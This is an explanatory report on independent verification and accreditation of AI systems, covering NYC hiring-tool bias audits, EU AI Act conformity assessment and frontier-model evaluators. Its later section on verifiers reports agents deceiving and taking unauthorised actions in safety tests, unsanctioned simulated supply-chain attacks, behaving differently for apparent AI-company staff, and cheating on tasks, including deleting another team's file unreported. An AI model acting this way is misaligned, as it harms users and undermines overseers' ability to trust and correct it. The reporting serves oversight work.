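# Independent accredited verification of AI system behaviour against safety and legal requirements

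## Verification, accreditation and the parties involved

Independent accredited verification of AI systems has two layers. An outside body, the verifier, checks whether an AI system, or the company that builds it, meets written requirements from a safety standard or the law. A second body checks the verifier and formally states whether it is competent and impartial for that kind of work. Such arrangements, generally called conformity assessment, have applied to electrical goods and medical devices for decades, but for AI they are new and patchy. They concern ordinary products that lawmakers regard as risky, such as software that screens job applicants or identifies people by their faces, and also the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models.

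Much of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard that ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, publish jointly. It defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. Somebody must first state the requirements (the criteria), the demonstration can come out negative, and even a favourable statement carries no legal guarantee by itself.

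Hiring software illustrates what verification might have to demonstrate. Workday makes personnel software, including features that match applicants to openings. More than 11,500 organisations use the software, according to court filings that Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Job applicants have sued the company, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, and no court has yet ruled on whether they are right. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday as saying that the technology looks only at job qualifications and that the company rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

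Workday, the developer, calls its tool safe and lawful. Each employer that uses the tool is a deployer, and both employers and job applicants would like to know whether to believe Workday. Its assertion combines claims about how the tool works, what happens to the people it scores, and how the company conducts itself. An outsider would have to check each of these differently.

### First, second and third parties

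Workday makes a first-party check when it tests its own product. An employer that tries the tool on old applications before buying it makes a second-party check, because it has a user's interest in the tool. Someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the tool makes a third-party check. In the standard's examples, an outside consultant whom the developer controls still counts as first party, and regulators who enforce consumer-protection law count as second party because they represent the interests of users.

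In this vocabulary, independence means only freedom from another organisation's control, while impartiality means objectivity about the result of the check. A verifier can have one without the other. It may have its own owners and staff and take no orders from Workday, yet still hope for next year's contract. New York City, which regulates hiring tools, tries to address both. Under the rules in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an auditor is not independent if it works for the employer or the vendor, if it was ever involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, or if it has a direct financial interest or a material indirect one in either company.

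### Who states what about whom

People in this field constantly use five terms and often confuse them. The terms differ in who is stating what, and about whom.

| Activity | Who makes the statement | What the statement covers | What it might look like for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Whoever ran the test | A characteristic of the object, measured by a set procedure | "On this data the tool advanced women at 0.9 times the rate of men." |
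| Inspection | An examiner | Whether the object meets detailed requirements, or general ones in the examiner's professional judgement | "The tool as installed here shows recruiters the required warning." |
| Audit | An auditor | How far the object meets requirements fixed beforehand, after gathering and weighing evidence | "The company follows its complaints procedure, except in two offices." |
| Certification | A third party | That a product, process or organisation meets the criteria | "This company's management of AI meets the standard." |
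| Accreditation | An accreditation body | That a verifier is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities | "This firm is fit to certify how companies manage AI." |

Anyone, including the developer, can test, inspect or audit. Certification and accreditation, by definition, come from a third party. When a developer vouches for its own product, the statement is called a declaration.

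Examples of this confusion are easy to find. In June 2025, Workday announced that it had earned two "accreditations" for its AI governance programme (Workday, 2025). Schellman, an assessment firm, had certified the company to ISO 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Coalfire, another assessment firm, had attested that Workday's practices matched a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither is an accreditation in the standard's sense. An accreditation would apply to Schellman itself, and would mean that an authority had found it fit to issue such certificates. Readers who see the word "accredited" may well assume that an authority has approved the tool.

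"Audit" is also used in different senses. New York City's *Local Law 144* defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, including tests for disparate impact, which means a worse result for one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The auditor must at least calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how well it scores them, and then divide each group's rate by that of the best-performing group to get an impact ratio. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and under the city's guidance an employer need not take any particular action after a bad result, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. Because the ratio has no requirement to meet, a bias audit is closer to a test than to an audit in the international sense, and it makes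 little sense to say that a tool "passed" one.

In ISO/IEC's narrow usage, verification confirms a claim about what has already happened, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A count of last year's applicants can help verify a claim about last year. An employer deciding whether to start using the tool next month needs validation, and even a favourable validation report confirms only that the claim about that use is plausible.

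### The chain of trust

A lawmaker sets a duty, a standards body turns it into criteria, an accreditation body approves a verifier, the verifier checks a developer, a deployer uses the developer's system, and the results affect the public. It is easiest to see what each party depends on by starting with the public.

Job applicants have the least information. They often do not know that an employer uses such a tool, which experts have suggested is one reason lawsuits are scarce. They also have to trust that the tool scoring them is the same as the one that was verified, which depends on the features and settings the deployer chooses. The deployer usually cannot see inside the product, so it relies on the developer's candour and the verifier's findings. The verifier also relies on the developer for access and often for its fee. The accreditation body judges whether the verifier has the skill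 to use that access, but only for a defined list of tasks (the scope of accreditation) and against an agreed description of a good check. The standards body provides that description, and if it is vague, careful and careless verifiers can both comply with it. Lawmakers, rather than a committee of engineers, have to decide how large a gap between the selection rates of men and women is tolerable, and they also have to fund enforcement of that limit.

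On paper, the European Union has a well-developed system for verification and accreditation. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who all work for Germany's accreditation body, describe it in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Private verifiers do the checking, and a single national accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority, assesses and monitors them. But stand-alone hiring tools bypass this system. The EU's AI Act classes employment software as high-risk but assigns it to "internal control", a procedure in which the developer assesses its own system without a notified body (a verifier that a member state has designated for the purpose). The rule is stricter for biometric systems, whose developers must generally bring in a notified body if they have not fully applied recognised standards.

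New York City has nearly the opposite arrangement, in which an outside party does the verification but almost nobody oversees that party. An employer may not use a hiring tool in the city without a bias audit from the past year. But auditors need no approval, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved auditors. It has also set no requirements for test data and no threshold for statistical significance. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for making sure that an audit took place. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners working under the law, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in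 December 2025, citing inaccurate compliance reviews and problems in the handling of complaints.

Trade associations opposing a Californian bill on AI auditors wrote that the auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", without comprehensive audit procedures or robust rules for auditors' conduct. They had an obvious motive to say this, but the legislature's own analysts came to much the same view. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a companion bill to set standards for AI audits, attributes the failure of earlier proposals to the lack of a framework for who may audit, by what standards, and how auditors would be held to account, rather than to a lack of interest in auditing.

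Accreditation bodies examine one another through peer assessment. For frontier models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter oversight by a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which could revoke a verifier's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The proposal is modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

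### Outputs, system and organisation

A verifier can examine three things, which correspond roughly to the claims in Workday's statement. The first is the system's outputs, meaning what the tool did with a given set of applications. The second is the system together with its safeguards, which include its settings, any filters, and the recruiter who is supposed to catch mistakes. The third is the developer's organisation, including its policies, records and practices. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

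A verifier's finding about a model's outputs can be correct for one employer and false for another that uses the same model. Suppose both employers use it to score similar pools of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The first interviews everyone who scores above 50, which is 600 men and 570 women, an impact ratio of 0.95. The second interviews only those who score above 80, which is 100 men and 60 women, a ratio of 0.60.

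The lawsuit challenges three Workday features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, Workday says the features were built by two different companies, learned from different data, and are switched on and configured by each customer. Workday argues this to stop applicants from suing as a group, and the judge will hear the motions in March 2027. If this is true, it is also an argument against a single certificate for "Workday's AI". New York's rules do not solve this problem, because they let an employer using a tool for the first time rely on an audit based entirely on other employers' applicants, even if those employers were hiring for quite different jobs.

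Good figures on outputs can also omit something important. The city's mandatory calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not disability. In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case allowed a claim that the software can screen people out by "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in an employment history. Even perfect impact ratios would have no bearing on that claim. Proof that the tool looks only at job qualifications wouldn't really help either, since a gap in a work record can look like a fact about qualifications. To test the claim, a verifier would have to examine the system itself and vary the gap while holding the rest of the résumé fixed.

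Certifying an organisation provides even less direct evidence of how its AI system behaves. Workday's *Responsible AI Practices* states that Coalfire evaluated the company's AI processes and Schellman certified its programme. About a year after those results, the judge largely refused to dismiss the latest claims against the software. This does not contradict the certificate, because the ruling decided only that the claims could go ahead, and the certificate did not cover whom the software rejects. A tool can be biased even when the company behind it is well run, or fair when the company is badly run, although a later update could change that.

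For frontier developers, the main danger is the opposite one. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one component and treats the result as a finding about the whole. A company may test its public model thoroughly and still do harm with a model it uses only internally, or have a model stolen, and testing the public model's outputs would reveal neither problem. Brundage and colleagues therefore conclude that frontier audits should cover the whole organisation. For a hiring tool, it seems more sensible to focus on outputs at each employer, because that is where applicants lose jobs.

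### Why AI is harder to check than a kettle

A kettle has one function and can injure people in only a few ways. A laboratory can test a few kettles from the production line and apply the results to the rest. A company's accounts are more complicated, but the auditor examines the previous year's transactions, which no longer change.

A hiring tool takes in whatever applicants write. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says it is easy to verify that a calculator has added two numbers correctly, but nearly impossible to work out how much weight an algorithm that assesses college applicants gave the essay relative to grades and extracurricular activities. Systems that generate text are also difficult to verify because they may answer the same question differently at different times, so one good answer proves little.

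The AI system being verified also changes during and after the check. Developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their behaviour. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion that was accurate when it was made may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. By contrast, a New York employer may rely on a bias audit for a year.

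Secrecy also limits verification, because developers treat the design of their systems as a trade secret and a verifier who sees only what a customer sees can check very little. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing everything would not solve this, since many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also point out that companies in other industries already show such material to financial auditors, product laboratories and hired penetration testers under controlled terms. Frontier AI has no settled terms of that kind. Developers that give outsiders access generally do so under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and how much of it others can read.

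## Turning safety and legal duties into checkable criteria

Laws and safety policies tend to state duties in words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "reasonable". A verifier cannot test a system against such words until somebody has decided what would count as a breach. That decision should produce a claim that evidence could disprove. The wording of the claim determines what access the verifier needs and which tests are worth running.

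### From a duty to a claim

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, cybersecurity and robustness (roughly, steady performance despite errors and unusual inputs). The developer must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But the article sets no numerical thresholds, so two competent engineers could agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether it complies.

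Suppose a hospital uses a tool that reads applications for nursing posts and marks each applicant as licensed or unlicensed. Nobody looks at the applications marked "unlicensed". A checkable version of the accuracy duty might be that version 4.2 of the tool, on its default settings, wrongly marks as unlicensed at most 1% of the nurses whose English-language applications state a valid licence. To test this, the verifier would pick 2,000 such applications at random from the past year, and two recruiters would label them by hand. These numbers are invented.

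| Part of the claim | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 4.2, default settings | The developer changes the tool and goes on citing the old result |
| Conditions of use | English-language applications for nursing posts | A hospital relies on the result when it hires surgeons |
| Behaviour | Marking a licensed nurse as unlicensed | The verifier counts misspelt street names along with lost jobs |
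| Measure | Share of licensed nurses whom the tool marks wrongly | The developer divides by all applicants, licensed or not, and the error rate looks smaller |
| Limit | At most 1% | Any result is compatible with compliance |
| Evidence | 2,000 applications that the verifier picks and recruiters label | The developer supplies the applications its tool handles best |

A tool that marked every applicant as licensed would still satisfy this claim, so the verifier needs another claim that limits how often the tool marks unlicensed applicants as licensed. Robustness needs its own claim too. The verifier could save the same applications in a different file format, or move the licence from the top of the page to the bottom, and require that the tool's answer change in no more than 1 case in 200. These claims don't cover cybersecurity, and the verifier should say so, or readers will assume that the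 claims cover the whole article.

Someone has to choose the 1% limit, because no measurement can determine it. If 2,000 licensed nurses apply, that limit allows the tool to reject 20 of them for a false reason. Whether this is acceptable depends on how easily they can object and how often a human clerk would make the same mistake. Ideally, a lawmaker or a standards committee would decide. If neither has, whoever sets the limit should set it before seeing the results, because afterwards it is very easy to conclude that the measured error rate is appropriate.

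Real audits often omit these details. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 bias audits that employers and vendors had published under New York City's Local Law 144. The researchers could not identify the job the employer used the tool for in 62% of them, or find the date of first use in 86%. Some employers had posted audits for both 2023 and 2024, but without version numbers it was hard to tell whether a change in the figures reflected a change in the tool.

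### Outcome and process criteria

The claims about the nursing tool are outcome criteria because they concern what the system does, whereas process criteria concern what the developer did. For example, a process criterion might require an engineer who did not write the new code to test the tool on 500 applications before each release and record the errors. The verifier would check this by reading the records and interviewing the engineer.

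An outcome criterion covers only the conditions of the test. If the licensing authority introduces a new kind of licence, last year's applications contain no examples of it, and the tool may reject every nurse who has one. Outcome criteria also work poorly for harms that are too rare to appear in a sample or too serious to wait for.

Process criteria have the opposite weakness, because a developer can follow the process and still release a bad tool. The engineer may test 500 applications before each release and record an error rate of 10% every time, and the company may release the tool anyway. The company has still complied unless the criterion also states what must happen after a bad result.

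*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assessing both process and outcomes. The verifier interviews people involved with a system, from managers to those it affects, and examines data, models and experimental results. The researchers tried the method on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and asked six experts for their views. The early results were encouraging, but the study did not try to show that a better process causes better outcomes. Kim and colleagues treat that as a widely accepted premise and describe process and outcome as "complementary but incomplete signals". The premise is plausible, but a verifier who checks only the process relies on it completely.

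According to Jacobs and colleagues, a notified body that assesses a biometric system under European law examines both the developer's quality management system and the product's technical documentation.

### Safety frameworks that developers write themselves

There are few agreed outcome criteria for the most serious risks from frontier models, so verifiers often have to use the developer's own. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, builds on this practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to check what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar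 legal frameworks, and Illinois also requires outside audits.

The obvious weakness is that the company writes the criteria it is audited against. Suppose one developer promises to "evaluate models for serious risks before major releases". Almost any conduct is consistent with this, since the developer decides what is serious and what is major. A competitor promises to run a named test, with a stated limit, before anyone outside the research team uses the model. An auditor is much more likely to find a breach at the second company, even if it is the more careful of the two, so both companies would learn to write vague promises.

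The argument for accepting such frameworks anyway is that nobody yet knows enough to write better criteria into law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and acting late may leave society exposed. The companies have much of the technical expertise, and a test a legislature chose three years ago would probably reveal little about today's models. Checking companies against their own promises also produces evidence about which tests they run and what they find. If a company breaks a promise it worded itself, regulators have reason to doubt its other statements.

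This is a good argument for using developers' frameworks for now, but a company's compliance with its framework doesn't show that its model is safe. A verifier can report separately on whether the company kept its promises and whether those promises were any good, judged against something external, such as what competitors promise. It can also list every sentence in the framework that no evidence could contradict. In carrying out the law, California officials still have to decide how detailed the frameworks must be, which will determine how much there is to verify.

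### The European standards for high-risk AI

The EU intends harmonised standards to clarify vague legal terms like "appropriate". European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and a developer that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A good standard would give the hospital's verifier a recognised way to measure the tool's errors, though not necessarily the 1% figure.

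The standards bodies missed their first deadline for the AI Act, in 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, then postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also requires the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", to help developers who must comply with both the AI Act and older product laws, such as those on machinery. At least those standards are still to come. A high-risk system that also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and meets certain of its conditions, counts as satisfying the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but this rule does not cover accuracy or robustness.

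Developers of biometric systems need a notified body when they cannot fully apply such standards, so outside verification is compulsory when the verifier has the least agreed guidance. Developers of hiring tools assess themselves in any case, and until the standards exist they also decide what "appropriate" means.

In the meantime, a verifier can still check whether the accuracy figures in the instructions for use are true, which requires no standard. For the other requirements, it can write criteria like those for the nursing tool, show them to the developer before testing, and publish them with the result so that others can object to the limits. Existing international standards can supply test methods, though following them does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The verifier should therefore conclude that the system met these criteria, rather than that it complies with the AI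 Act. It may also have less documentation to review, because the amendment lets small and mid-sized developers submit simplified technical documentation on a Commission form, which notified bodies must accept.

### Which legal questions a test can settle

Some legal questions are factual. An employer either posted the required notice or did not, and anyone with the right data can calculate a selection rate. Other questions require a person with legal authority to weigh factors that no test measures.

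Many provisions mix criteria that can be tested with criteria that require judgement. The July 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with a different purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent them. A verifier can test reproducibility by sending the system a fixed set of forbidden requests and counting how many succeed. But if 3 in 1,000 succeed, a regulator or court has to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. Testing the system also can't show whether the person pictured consented.

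Proportionality can also be checked only in part. Another part of the amendment lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only as far as "strictly necessary" and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. A verifier can confirm that the developer restricted access to the data and deleted it afterwards. It can also repeat the bias check with synthetic data and report how much the check misses. But whether the improvement justifies the intrusion is a legal judgement, as is whether an operator has a lawful basis for processing people's faces, however low the system's error rate.

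A test can show that a hiring tool selects women less often than men, but this difference does not prove that anyone intended it or that the tool is illegal. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the central question of US civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces much of that law. A statistician can find out whether applicants with high scores later do better work, but somebody still has to decide which work matters. A nurse's speed with paperwork, for example, may be easier to measure than the nurse's care of patients.

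Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group. But the EEOC calls this "merely a rule of thumb". A tool may be lawful below that threshold or unlawful above it, so a verifier should report the ratio of the two rates and let a court decide whether the tool is lawful.

### Local Law 144 in practice

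New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the law took effect in July 2023 after two delays. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) makes the impact ratio the main figure in these audits. This ratio is each group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group.

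For a tool that scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The ratio between the groups' shares depends on this cut-off, so it can hide large disparities among the top scorers. For example, if equal numbers of men and women apply and equal numbers score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and they are 70 men and 30 women.

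Auditors had trouble even with applying the formula. By definition, no ratio can exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The law sets no pass mark and leaves much to the auditor, including, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out data from particular periods if they disclose the choice. They may also use "test data" when there is too little data from real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found some cases in which a random-number function generated the scores of made-up applicants, and another in which the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such an audit seems unlikely to reveal anything about the tool.

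Employers decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different duties, depending on how they describe their own decisions.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers complied. They took a random sample of 391 employers, largely from a list of those that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students found and invited employers to correct errors. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell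 applicants about the tool. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the roughly 95% of employers with no posted audit were breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They explain that such an employer may not use this kind of tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

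Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But people in the audit industry, interviewed for the companion study *Auditing Work*, said that in their experience many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the rule. They also said that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they could not establish why.

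Employers have a motive to publish selectively. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the law costs an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone win a much larger discrimination suit. They say their data cannot prove that employers hide bad audits, and the auditors gave only impressions, not measurements, but hiding bad audits still seems the most likely explanation.

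Gerchick and colleagues collected audits up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. An audit with thirty ratios counts even if only one is low, so this conflicts with the earlier result less than it appears to. A more basic problem is that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. If there were also 20 applicants who did not state their sex, and all were women, the true rate for women could be anywhere from 40 in 120 to 60 in 120, and the ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1. On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and the share falls to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the rest. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic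 data for the vast majority of applicants.

The city department that enforces the law was poorly placed to notice any of this. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its then head told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to address this, and had not had many complaints. One reason may be that complaints were not getting through. In a state audit later that year, according to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, whereas the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, and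 plans to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions, and it advises companies to list their hiring tools. More inspectors should catch more botched audits, but they will struggle to contradict an employer who says the interview counted for more than the score. Wright and colleagues therefore propose that the law cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. An inspector could check this from the tool's output. The AI Act has a similar loophole, since a system on its high-risk list is not classed as high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, and the developer makes the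 first judgement on this.

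## Choosing who verifies

Clear criteria are useful only if someone can check whether they are met. New York City's inspectors had legal authority over employers but lacked the expertise to judge a bias audit. Wright and colleagues, who had that expertise, had no authority to demand records.

The table compares seven kinds of verifier. It describes the typical case, and individual organisations vary a great deal.

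| Verifier | Technical skill | Independence | Access | Legal power | Freedom to publish | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High for frontier models | No clients, but ministers may want the industry's investment | Deep, if the developer agrees | Usually none | Good, within secrecy rules | Small |
| Regulator | Uneven | High | Whatever the law lets it demand | High | Limited during a case | Small for the number of companies |
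| Product-safety certifier | High on devices, newer to AI | The developer is the client | Technical files and site visits | Can refuse a certificate | Low | Large |
| Accountancy firm | Strong on records, weaker on models | The developer is the client, often for other services too | Records and staff, by contract | None | Low | Very large |
| Specialist non-profit | High | Depends on donors | Sometimes deep, by agreement | None | High, if the agreement protects it | Small |
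| Commercial tester | High in its speciality | Developers may be customers | Often a customer's, sometimes more | None | High for its own projects | Medium |
| Academics and journalists without consent | Varies | High | Whatever the public can see | None | High, apart from the risk of a lawsuit | Small and irregular |

### Government institutes and regulators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models performed against a simulated company network. AISI built the network, Zero Energy, with the US security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Nobody deliberately planted a way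 in. The models began on an attacker's machine without login details and had to take administrative control of the part of the network used for research. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

Few other verifiers could have done this. AISI had expert help from the state's security agency, and it ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. It had also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

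AISI disclosed a mistake in its setup too. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines at its edge. The result is better evidence about an attacker who already has access to the network than about one who starts outside it. Readers could not have learned this from the success rate, so they depended on AISI to disclose it. According to Zorz, AISI also acknowledged that the network had no human defenders or cloud services, and that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because the feature did not work well in the simulation.

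Tests of this kind can also cause harm. In August 2026 Stokel-Walker reported, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. The next month AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its instructions. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so no action could reach a real computer (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

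AISI is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation. Its Zero Energy results so far cover only OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other companies' models later.

A regulator can legally require things that AISI has to request. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The commission alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in largely Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. No voluntary verifier could have imposed that ban. But Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban came too late to protect the customers the company had accused.

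A regulator can have legal power without technical skill, as New York's inspectors showed, but it can use outside experts. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint such experts to evaluate it.

### Certifiers and accountancy firms

Product-safety certifiers check a product and its paperwork against a standard. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist's review. For a device in that risk class, a certifier known as a notified body must examine the developer's quality system and technical documentation, including clinical evidence. Certifiers have decades of experience doing this. A developer who fails cannot sell the device in the EU.

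Certifiers can miss fraud. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers did not generally have to test devices or make unannounced visits unless there were signs of a problem. EU law has since made unannounced visits compulsory for medical devices. Software makes such deception easier, because a developer can show the certifier one version and sell another without altering a production line.

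Accountancy firms have far more staff than any AI institute and long practice in tracing decisions through an organisation's records. In 2025 Deloitte published a review, commissioned by the Australian government, of the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte found that officials could not properly trace the system's rules back to the legislation, a problem an outside reviewer should notice. But the report also cited academic works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model for part of the work, and repaid some of its fee, but maintained that its findings stood.

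One embarrassing report shows that a large firm's name is poor evidence of skill in checking AI, and that somebody outside the contract should be able to read the result. It does not show that accountants are unfit for the work.

### Specialist non-profits and commercial testers

Small specialist organisations do much of the outside testing of frontier models. Transluce, a non-profit, reported in August 2026 that models given the same tasks behaved differently when its researchers changed only the user's apparent identity. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the effects were small on average, but the models were more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. A verifier working inside the company might therefore see better behaviour than the public does.

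Transluce has more freedom to pursue such questions because no client pays for its evaluations. However, its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic donated 38% of its revenue in 2025. The companies themselves gave nothing.

Other non-profits get much deeper access by working with a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, another non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. The company chose all of these verifiers itself. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether the arrangement will create meaningful oversight. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, calls placing auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural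 capture".

In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners call for evaluators to keep full editorial control. They also want developers to have no ownership of the evaluator, no other significant business with it, and no right to make payment depend on the findings. These conditions would rule out the most blatant conflicts of interest. But Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the Forum's longer standard misses pending job offers and cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That hope seems the hardest problem to solve, because a non-profit that specialises in frontier models has only a handful of companies to study.

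Commercial testers have different strengths. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

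A buyer can use these figures to compare rival developers on the same test, which Zero Energy does not yet allow. Gray Swan also works quickly, and had results for models only two weeks old. It can recruit on a scale no public institute is likely to match. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, and about 2.8% of the attempts succeeded.

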